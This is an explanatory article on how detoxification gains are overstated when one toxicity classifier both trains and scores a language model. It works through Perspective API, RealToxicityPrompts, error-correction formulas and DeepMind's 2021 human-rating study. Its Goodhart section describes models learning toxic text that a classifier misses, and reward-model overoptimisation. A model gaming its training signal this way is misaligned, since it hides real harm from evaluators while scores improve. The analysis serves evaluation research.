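# Overstated detoxification gains when one classifier both trains and scores a language model

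## Toxicity classifiers and their two roles

Language models are trained on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and can reproduce the insults, slurs and threats it contains. Detoxification is any change to a language model, its training data or its decoding (the procedure that picks each next word) that aims to make the output less toxic. Most research on language models takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit has run since 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion.

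People cannot read enough of a language model's output to tell whether detoxification worked, so researchers use a toxicity classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the text is to be toxic. The scoring classifier is the one that produces the published scores. A classifier can also help detoxify the model, for instance by identifying documents for the developer to remove from the training data. A classifier used this way is the training classifier.

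When one classifier both trains and scores a language model, the score may improve for two reasons. The model may write less toxic text, or it may write toxic text of a kind that the classifier regularly scores as harmless (a blind spot). The second kind of improvement is overfitting to the classifier, and the score alone does not distinguish it from real progress.

### How researchers build a classifier

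Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) give a full account of the procedure in *Ex Machina*. They built a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, a narrower target than toxicity. Only about 1% of a random sample of comments were attacks, too few to learn from, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. About 17% of these added comments were attacks. At least ten crowd workers labelled each of the resulting 115,737 comments, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.45.

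Wulczyn and colleagues kept that disagreement in the labels. If seven of ten workers called a comment an attack, its target value was 0.7 rather than 1. They fitted a model to predict the target from short runs of characters in the comment. For a target share p and a prediction q, the fitting procedure minimises −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], which is smallest when q equals p. The model's score therefore estimates the share of annotators who would call the comment an attack. Models fitted to these shares also predicted the majority verdict better than models fitted to the majority verdict. The best of the simpler models did at least as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers.

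Turning a classifier's score into a label requires a threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, where false positives (harmless comments that the classifier flags) and false negatives (attacks that it misses) were equally numerous in a random sample. Precision and recall were both 0.63 at that threshold, so 37 of every 100 flagged comments were not attacks, and the classifier missed 37 of every 100 attacks. The estimated number of attacks was still correct because the two kinds of error cancelled out. This happened with ordinary Wikipedia comments, but there is no general reason to expect it with a language model's output, especially if the same classifier was used to modify the model.

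The most widely shared toxicity labels come from Civil Comments, a collection of comments from English-language news sites. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million of these comments with labels in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Crowd workers followed Perspective API's guidelines and chose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". About 8% of the comments counted as toxic. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), most comments had up to ten annotators, and the dataset stores the share who labelled each comment toxic. Perspective API uses similar data in larger amounts. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) used 38 million labelled records for a later version, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API*.

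High accuracy on such data is easy to reach because few of the comments are toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a general-purpose language model, on the Civil Comments shares to classify toxicity, and it reached 96.8% accuracy. With toxic comments at 8%, a program that labeled every comment non-toxic would reach about 92%. Welbl and colleagues also warn that the classifier's scores are often misread as measuring severity. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily nastier.

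All of these labels are for comments written by people, and accuracy drops on machine-written text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared Perspective API with their own judgements on two samples of 100 texts. Agreement was 88% on web documents and 80% on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and the correlation between scores and judgements fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small and the judges were three of the paper's authors, so the figures are approximate. Later work tends to cite the higher agreement figure. For example, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, justify a threshold of 0.5 for language model output by citing 88% agreement with human raters, which is the figure for web documents.

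### Four points of entry

A training classifier can enter detoxification at four points.

The earliest is the filtering of training data, in which the developer scores every document in the corpus and drops the high-scoring ones before training. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4, a large web corpus, by removing documents that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus respectively. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. Filtering is common, though not everyone thinks it wise. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first but became less toxic than the others once the researchers steered them.

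Rejection happens after the model has written something. The system generates several candidate texts and returns one with a low toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four candidates and returned the first that their BERT classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did.

Steering changes the numbers inside the model during generation to lower the predicted toxicity of the text it produces. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), an early method that many studies use for comparison, gets the direction of change from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Saglam and Kalogerias's method uses only toxicity scores. It makes small random changes to the numerical form of the prompt, generates a completion for each, and estimates from the scores which direction lowers toxicity. It then takes a step in that direction and repeats the process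 until the score falls below 0.5, usually within a few rounds. Saglam and Kalogerias give Perspective API as an example of a scorer that could guide these steps, and they also use it to measure their results.

Finally, the classifier can supply a reward. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates texts, a reward model scores them, and each update makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring texts. For detoxification, a low toxicity score earns a high reward. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses a closely related method in which the training signal comes from probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The researchers counted toxic outputs with a separate classifier and kept two other probes out of training as a check.

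The risk of overfitting should grow with how much a method searches against the classifier. A data filter applies the classifier once, to human-written documents, before any model exists that could exploit its mistakes. Rejection sampling picks the best of a few texts. A classifier used as a reward can influence thousands of updates, during which the model may drift towards wording that no annotator labelled.

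### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Gehman and colleagues made their comparison with human judgement while building the test that most of this literature uses. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from each of four ranges of Perspective API score, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A language model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Perspective API scores each continuation without the prompt. Papers usually report results separately for the roughly 22,000 prompts that scored as toxic themselves and the 77,000 that did not.

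Expected Maximum Toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Probability of Toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. (The threshold is "at least 0.5" in the paper's text but "above 0.5" in its code, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) noticed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.) The invented scores below illustrate both measures, with five continuations per prompt to save space.

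| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest | Any above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04, 0.10, 0.07, 0.62, 0.12 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.03, 0.05, 0.02, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.08 | No |
| C | 0.71, 0.55, 0.90, 0.33, 0.64 | 0.90 | Yes |
| D | 0.20, 0.48, 0.15, 0.31, 0.09 | 0.48 | No |

Expected Maximum Toxicity is (0.62 + 0.08 + 0.90 + 0.48) / 4 = 0.52. Probability of Toxicity is 2 / 4 = 0.50, but only five of the twenty continuations (0.25) score above 0.5. Prompts A and C count equally towards Probability of Toxicity, although A produced one toxic continuation and C produced four.

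Both measures describe the worst case, so they depend on how many continuations the researchers draw. If each continuation independently has a 5% chance of scoring above 0.5, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five continuations and 72% with 25. HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, draws five, and AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page accordingly warns against comparing its figures with the original ones. Other studies don't measure the worst case. *GAPS* (2026), a paper on a recent steering method, draws ten continuations per prompt and reports the share that a classifier labels toxic.

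Relying on a single highest score also magnifies the effect of the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless continuation in a hundred, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a Probability of Toxicity of about 22%. Scores near the maximum are also a poor measure of severity. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, gives very different toxic texts nearly the same score, just under 1.

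Gehman and colleagues reported that unmodified GPT-2 had an Expected Maximum Toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic prompts. Its Probability of Toxicity was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. Many later papers claim reductions relative to these baselines.

### Degrees of overlap

The training and scoring classifiers overlap completely when they are the same model, as when Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter training data and to score the resulting language model. They could have filtered with BERT, but chose Perspective API because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. From any toxic document that Perspective API fails to filter out, the language model can then learn a kind of toxicity that Perspective API will also miss when scoring.

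Two different models may still share training labels. The BERT classifier of Welbl and colleagues was trained on Civil Comments, and so was one version of Detoxify, according to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). Using one to detoxify and the other to score would remove the quirks of a single model but keep whatever the annotators had missed. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) has this kind of overlap. It draws its toxic and non-toxic examples from comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition, and its main scorer, toxic-bert, is a Detoxify model trained on Jigsaw's competition data. The study adds three other scorers, including one for offensive tweets and a commercial service, so readers can check whether the result depends on toxic-bert.

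Two classifiers are more separate when they are trained on different labels, even if the labels follow the same definition of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues rejected outputs with a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments and scored the rest with Perspective API, to avoid using one classifier for both. But annotators had labelled Civil Comments under Perspective API's guidelines. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that toxicity benchmarks usually share this annotation scheme, so agreement among them shows that they follow the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity. A scorer with a different definition would avoid this problem, but any disagreement might then come from the definition rather than from overfitting.

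Human raters are the most independent of the training classifier, but not fully independent. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters answer choices matching those used by Perspective API's annotators. Such raters can catch toxic text that the classifier missed, but their ratings cannot show that their shared definition of toxicity is a good one. They also disagree with one another about as often as Wulczyn's crowd workers did.

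A scoring classifier is held out only if it was not used to detoxify the model or to choose the model's settings. The second condition is easy to break. If a team tries ten steering strengths and publishes the one that scores best on a separate classifier, it has used that classifier to choose a setting.

### The size of the overstatement

The overstatement is the amount by which the reported fall in toxicity exceeds the fall that people would find in the same outputs. Let C₀ and C₁ be the shares of outputs that the scoring classifier flags before and after detoxification, and let H₀ and H₁ be the shares that people would call toxic. The overstatement is then (C₀ − C₁) − (H₀ − H₁).

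Suppose the share of outputs that the classifier labels toxic falls from 40% to 10%, while the share that people label toxic falls from 36% to 14%. The reported drop is 30 percentage points (a 75% reduction), but the drop according to people is 22 points (61%). Toxicity fell substantially, but the reported figure overstates the drop by 8 points.

The same expression can be rearranged as (C₀ − H₀) − (C₁ − H₁), the classifier's net error before detoxification minus its net error after. A classifier that is too strict by the same margin both times still measures the fall correctly. It overstates the fall when false negatives become more common or false positives become less common. If false positives become more common instead, the expression can become negative, which means the classifier measures a smaller fall than people would.

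## Why a classifier cannot see the toxic text it let through

Calculating the overstatement requires human labels for the same outputs, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 texts and 100 of them are toxic. Classifier A catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, so it flags 80 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones. The measured toxicity rate is therefore 9.8%, close to the true 10%.

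The developer deletes the 98 flagged texts and keeps the other 902, of which 20 (2.2%) are toxic. If the developer runs classifier A on the 902 texts, it flags none, because every one has already passed the same test. True toxicity fell by 7.8 percentage points, but the measured drop is 9.8 points. The classifier therefore overstates the drop by 2 points and makes a 78% reduction look like a 100% reduction. Rejection sampling gives the same result if the system redraws until a text passes, because each replacement comes from the same model and must pass the same test.

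A much worse classifier would also have produced a zero. One that caught only 30% of toxic texts would flag 48 texts and leave 70 toxic ones among the remaining 952 (7.4%), but its score for that remainder would still be zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an equally uninformative zero from a working product, in which a language model checked a food-ordering assistant's conversations. In one batch, the model flagged no failures, although human review confirmed 23 defects. The paper concludes that a zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

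### Scoring the remainder with another classifier

The obvious remedy is to score the 902 texts with a held-out classifier. Suppose classifier B is as accurate as A and its errors are independent of A's. B also flags 98 of the original 1,000 texts. Of the remaining 902, it flags 16 of the 20 toxic texts and, on average, 17.6 of the 882 harmless ones, for a total of 3.7% of the 902. The measured drop is therefore 6.1 points, less than the true drop of 7.8.

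This happens because B's two kinds of error nearly cancel out before the deletion but not after it. Among the original texts, B misses 20 toxic ones and wrongly flags 18 harmless ones. Among the remaining texts, it misses 4 and still wrongly flags about 18. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the toxicity rate at which the errors balance. The rate is f / (f + 1 − s), where s is the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches and f is the share of harmless texts that it flags. For B, it is 9.1%. The classifier undercounts toxic texts when the true rate is above that level and overcounts them when it is below. Detoxification took the model from just above that level to well below it.

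However, the errors of A and B are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that B misses 10 of the 20 toxic texts that A missed, instead of the 4 expected by chance. B's score for the remaining texts then drops to 3.1%. If half of A's false positives are also false positives for B, then B wrongly flags only 9 of the 882 remaining harmless texts, and its score drops further, to 2.1%.

| Scorer | Toxic texts flagged after deletion (of 20) | Harmless texts flagged (of 882) | Measured toxicity after deletion | Measured drop, in points |
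|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 9.8 |
| B, independent errors | 16 | 17.6 | 3.7% | 6.1 |
| B, half of the misses shared | 10 | 17.6 | 3.1% | 6.7 |
| B, half of the misses and false positives shared | 10 | 9 | 2.1% | 7.7 |
| Perfect labels | 20 | 0 | 2.2% | 7.8 |

When the two classifiers share half of their errors of each kind, B's measured drop is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the 10 toxic texts B misses nearly cancel out the 9 harmless ones it flags. The more errors the two classifiers share, the closer B's result comes to A's. Without human labels, a researcher cannot tell which row of the table applies.

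Research on language models that grade other models' answers suggests that automatic judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If A's and B's misses had the same correlation, B would miss about 7 of the 20 that A misses, which lies between the two cases above. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge with a quite different design, so a different design does not guarantee independent errors. None of these studies tested toxicity classifiers, though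 many of those classifiers also share training labels.

### Correcting the flagged share

If s and f are known, a researcher can work back from the flagged share to the true share. Let p be the share of texts that are toxic and m the share that the classifier flags. The flagged texts consist of the toxic ones it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

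p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for automatic judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that s exceed f, meaning that the judge does better than guessing. By the same formula, an independent classifier understates progress, because the measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by s − f (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). For B, the measured difference is 0.78 × 7.8, or 6.1 points.

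The correction works for B when its errors are independent. B's score of 3.7% becomes (0.0373 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 2.2%, the true figure. The correction fails for A because it turns A's score of zero into −0.02 / 0.78, or −2.6%, which is impossible. The values s = 0.80 and f = 0.02 described A on the original texts. On the texts that A itself passed, s and f are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

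A less obvious failure occurs when B shares half of A's misses. Correcting B's score of 3.1% with the old values gives 1.4%, so the corrected drop is 8.6 points. The held-out classifier, which had understated the gain, now overstates it. B catches only 10 of the 20 toxic texts that remain, and with s = 0.5 the formula gives 2.2% again.

The correction therefore works only if s and f are the same after detoxification as before. Lee and colleagues defend reusing them because their corrected estimate stays accurate when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided the judge's error rate on each kind stays the same. Reusing them would work for a language model that wrote fewer toxic texts of the same sorts. But detoxification guided by a classifier mostly removes the sorts of toxic text that the classifier catches, and s can differ enormously between sorts. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins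 (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 sentences to probe Perspective API, most of them sarcasm, blackmail, sexual harassment, stereotyping and other toxic text designed to get a low score. Perspective API caught 5% of the sentences that the researchers rated toxic. It gave a score of 0.25 to "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact." The 5% shows how far s could fall if a language model drifted towards such sentences, though it doesn't measure performance on ordinary comments.

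Even for ordinary comments, the same score can mean different things. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, had crowd workers label about 3,500 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube under Perspective API's definition of toxicity. A comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic if it came from YouTube. In May 2022 the classifier changed and began to give many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick also simulated what happens when a researcher wrongly assumes that a classifier responds to toxic and harmless texts as it did before, which is the assumption behind the correction. With a weak classifier, the estimated share was 98% when the true share was 33%. They conclude that estimating prevalence with a classifier trained on other data is never safe unless people label some of the new data.

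Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can be worse than not correcting them. He compared two small language models on biology questions, where one was actually 4.8 points more accurate. Both of his automatic judges were much worse at grading that model's answers, and their raw scores put it about 12 points behind. After the correction, it was 22 points behind according to one judge and 33 according to the other, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Evaluating detoxification also means comparing two models, the original and the detoxified one, and it is harder because the developer has deliberately changed how one of them writes.

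Measuring s again takes many labels when toxic text is rare. A random sample of 1,000 outputs at 2.2% toxicity contains about 22 toxic texts, and an estimate of s from 22 texts has a standard error of about 9 points. Labelling only the flagged texts would take less work, but it cannot measure s, because the toxic texts the classifier missed are unflagged. Having people label a large random sample already gives a direct estimate of p, so Wu and Resnick consider the classifier of limited use for a single dataset, except to choose which texts people should label.

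At very low toxicity, the correction also becomes very sensitive to errors in f. If one text in a thousand is toxic, a classifier with B's error rates flags 2.08% of texts. A researcher who takes f to be 1.9% instead of 2% will then estimate toxicity at 0.23%, more than twice the true rate, and one who takes it to be 2.1% will get a negative number. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that at about one case in a thousand, unless the classifier is nearly perfect, false positives outnumber true cases and the corrected count is meaningless.

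### Four causes of disagreement with people

Classifier A's zero is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four forms of the law, and two of them matter most here. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing by the measure also selects its errors, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In detoxification, this means selecting text that the classifier wrongly scores as non-toxic. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into unusual territory where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In detoxification, this happens when the language model learns to write text that falls in the classifier's blind spots. Classifiers and people can also come to disagree without any optimisation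 against the classifier, because toxic text has become rare or because the scores have bunched together.

A filter keeps the toxic texts its classifier misses along with the harmless ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this kind of selection on errors in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Adding questions helped because the errors depended on which questions happened to be in the set. Adding texts does not help with a classifier's blind spot, because the classifier makes the same mistake every time.

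Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study lasting errors of that sort in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. They then applied a standard method, which uses one predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, and it estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also constructed examples in which a second model, trained on separate data, did not remove the false gains because both models were biased in the same direction.

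Selection cannot create toxic text, so the 20 toxic texts that passed the filter were there from the start.

When the classifier steers the language model or supplies its reward, the model can learn to write kinds of toxic text that the classifier misses and that the model rarely wrote before. Suppose that after such training, 1,000 new texts include 60 toxic ones, all of a kind that A misses. A flags only 2% of the 940 harmless texts, so measured toxicity falls from 9.8% to 1.9%. True toxicity falls from 10% to 6%, so A overstates the improvement by 3.9 percentage points. The number of toxic texts that A misses has tripled, from 20 to 60. If it had risen to 120, the model would be more toxic than before training, but A's score would still have fallen to 1.8%.

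In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between measure and goal are. Swear words may be one source of such gaps. Perspective API flagged all 18 harmless sentences with swear words in a test by Piedras and colleagues, so a language model could lower its score by dropping the swear words and keeping the insults. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same pattern with length. If good answers tend to be long, a reward model may come to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

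As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are wrong, even if s and f stay the same. At 10% toxicity, 80 of A's 98 flags are right, or 82%. At 0.5%, 1,000 texts contain 5 toxic ones. A catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the 995 harmless texts, so only 17% of its flags are right. It flags 2.4% of all texts, nearly five times the true figure, and that share can never fall below 2% however harmless the model becomes. Perspective API's scores suit text that is much more often toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them on a set that was half toxic, where 98% of A's flags would be right.

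The correlation between a classifier's scores and human ratings depends on how widely the scores are spread as well as on how good they are. If detoxification shrinks the spread to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation of r becomes u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²), assuming that the relation is linear and that the average rating at each score and the scatter around it stay the same. Gehman and colleagues' correlation of 0.65 for GPT-2 would drop to 0.39 if the spread halved. Agreement measures that allow for chance behave similarly. Two annotators in *Catching One in Five* agreed on 90% of conversations, but their Cohen's kappa, one such measure, was only 0.61 because defects were rare and they would have agreed on 74% by chance.

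The four causes leave different traces in human labels:

| Cause | Toxic texts missed, per 1,000 outputs | Flagged texts | Measured drop in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on errors | About as many as before | Few or none left | Too large, within limits |
| Movement into blind spots | More than before | Few toxic ones left | Too large, and more so as training continues |
| Falling prevalence | Fewer, in step with toxicity | Mostly harmless, but no more false positives than before | Too small |
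| Narrower score range | No change implied | Right as often as before at the same score | Unaffected; only the correlation falls |

These causes can act together, and a low correlation or many false positives does not by itself show overfitting. For example, Welbl and colleagues found that most of the texts their classifier rated as likely toxic after strong detoxification were harmless, but a drop in the prevalence of toxic text could produce this result by itself. To detect whether toxic text has moved into the classifier's blind spots, a study has to ask people to rate low-scoring texts, not only high-scoring ones.

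## DeepMind's 2021 comparison of classifier scores with human ratings

In September 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind announced the results of a well-known detoxification study. Several methods could already sharply reduce the toxicity scores that Perspective API gave a language model's output. The team pushed these scores close to zero and then asked people to rate low-scoring texts, to check whether they also found the output less toxic.

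### Three methods and their automatic scores

The team started from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on C4. To test data filtering, they trained the same model from scratch on each of the three filtered versions of C4, made with Perspective API thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or higher, so the strictest filter, which removed 78% of the documents, mostly removed text that was probably harmless. Welbl and colleagues note that their thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments, and that such low thresholds may undo some of Jigsaw's work to reduce bias, which concentrates on higher scores.

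Besides filtering the training data, DeepMind's team tested rejection sampling with its BERT classifier, steering with PPLM, and combinations of the three methods. PPLM's small classifier was trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition. Perspective API was therefore both the training and the scoring classifier only when the team filtered the training data. The table gives the Probability of Toxicity over 25 continuations.

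| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with PPLM (best earlier result) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| DeepMind's model, unmodified | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| BERT rejection | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Data filtered at 0.05, BERT rejection | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

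Welbl and colleagues describe the combined result as a 6-fold reduction on toxic prompts and a 17-fold reduction on non-toxic prompts. Both figures are relative to the best result of Gehman and colleagues, which came from a different language model. The 17-fold figure is also imprecise because it depends on a value rounded to 0.01. The unrounded value could be between 0.005 and 0.015, so the reduction could be anything from 11-fold to 34-fold. The measure reached zero on text generated without a prompt, and Welbl and colleagues concluded that they had "exhausted this metric".

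On all three kinds of prompt, BERT rejection lowered the toxicity measured by Perspective API more than filtering the training data with Perspective API did. A model can therefore get a very low score even when one classifier is used to detoxify it and another to score it. The low score may still reflect errors that the two classifiers share.

### How people rated the outputs

For the human ratings, Welbl and colleagues generated continuations of up to 100 tokens instead of the benchmark's 20 and cut each one at the end of its last full sentence. Twenty tokens often give a reader too little context, and stopping at a fixed length can leave a fragment such as "ass" from a longer word, which raises the classifier's score.

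Random sampling would have produced hardly any high-scoring texts from the detoxified models. The team therefore sorted the texts into four bands by Perspective API's score for the prompt and continuation together, and drew fixed shares from each band:

| Perspective API score | Share of the sample | Texts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 35% | 105 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 35% | 105 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 15% | 45 |
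| 0.75 and above | 15% | 45 |

DeepMind prepared 300 texts for each setting, a quarter of them from toxic prompts, and weighted the texts when averaging the ratings to correct for over-sampling. To protect the annotators, it limited texts scoring above 0.5 to 30%. Even so, 62% of the annotators reported at least once that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

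At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. They judged only what the continuation added to the prompt, so a compliment that followed an insulting prompt counted as non-toxic. The team dropped the "not sure" ratings (1% of the total), counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.48 across all models. The raters disagreed over sarcasm, quoted insults, news reports about violence, discriminatory political opinions and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis.

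Human ratings confirmed that the various detoxification methods reduced average toxicity. Models with lower average Perspective API scores also mostly had lower average toxicity ratings from humans. If the low scores had come entirely from toxic text that the classifier missed, the average human ratings would not have fallen.

The classifier scores and human ratings agree on the order of the models, but this doesn't show that they agree on the size of the improvement. The order would be the same if people had found half the reduction that the classifier measured. Welbl and colleagues published the averages in a scatter plot rather than a table. Their headline 6-fold and 17-fold reductions describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they have no equivalent in the average human ratings. The study doesn't report how much the classifier overstated the improvement.

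The study also had too few ratings to detect a shift of a percentage point or two toward toxic text that the classifier scores low, though it is good evidence against a large shift. Most outputs of a strongly detoxified model have low scores, but only about 105 of the 300 rated texts came from the lowest band. Even if people had judged all 105 harmless, the true toxicity rate in that band could have been as high as 2.8% (the upper 95% limit).

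### False positives among the highest scores

Among texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75, the average score stayed near 0.85 in every setting, while the average human rating dropped towards zero as Welbl and colleagues strengthened the detoxification. Most of the high-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models were harmless. They included a description of a beer (0.90), an advertisement for lessons on the double bass (0.95) and a review of a music app called "Idiot B+" (0.81).

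Words for minority groups were common in the flagged continuations, which were those that scored above 0.5. "Gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unmodified model's continuations but in 4.1% of its flagged ones. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" was 3.9% for the unmodified model and 11.7% for the model trained on filtered data. One author read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

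The classifier was the same throughout, so the rise from 4.1% to 30.2% does not mean that filtering made it more biased. Suppose that 41 of 1,000 flagged texts contain the word "gay". If those 41 stay and the other 959 become ten times rarer, 41 of the remaining 137 contain the word, or 30%. The share can therefore rise this much without any increase in the number of such texts. Filtering removed most of the other flagged text, so an error the classifier was already making accounted for a larger share of what remained.

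These false positives make the detoxified models look more toxic than they are, so the measured drop in toxicity is too small. People usually cite the study for the opposite error, an overstated drop, which is also what overfitting to the classifier would produce.

In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), researchers edited Qwen2-7B, an open language model, to stop it from giving unsafe responses. On English prompts, their safety classifier flagged 84 responses as unsafe before the edit and 7 after it, while two annotators who settled their disagreements by discussion flagged 88 and 3. The fall was 77 by the classifier's count and 85 by the annotators'. Unsafe responses are a broader category than toxic text, but here too the classifier overstated how many remained after the edit.

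If most remaining flags are wrong, a developer who lowers the score further may only remove harmless sentences about gay people or Muslims. Welbl and colleagues thought it unclear whether further reductions would make the output any less toxic to a human reader. They called for measures closer to what people perceive as toxic, with a separate test set for each type of toxicity. Several of them then worked on how to design such tests in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), which describes six characteristics that a benchmark designer should consider and applies them to Perspective API as a case study.

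### Testing for overfitting with two classifiers

Figures in an appendix to the DeepMind paper allow a more direct test. Welbl and colleagues calculated how well the human ratings correlated with scores from Perspective API and BERT in eight settings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Perspective API had filtered the training data and BERT had filtered the outputs, so each classifier can serve as a check on the other. If overfitting weakened a classifier's agreement with people, Perspective API's correlation with human ratings should drop more than BERT's under data filtering, widening BERT's lead. Under BERT rejection, BERT's correlation should drop more, shrinking that lead.

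| Setting | BERT | Perspective API | BERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Data filtered at 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Data filtered at 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Data filtered at 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| BERT rejection | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Data filtered at 0.05, BERT rejection | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| All three methods | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

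The results for the strictest data filter match what overfitting predicts. The correlation between Perspective API's scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while BERT's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. The results for BERT rejection do not fit that prediction, because BERT's correlation held at 0.62 even though BERT had chosen the texts, and Perspective API's dropped to 0.35 even though it had played no part in choosing them. BERT's lead grew by about the same amount under both methods. When all three methods were combined, the heaviest intervention in the study, both correlations returned to their starting levels.

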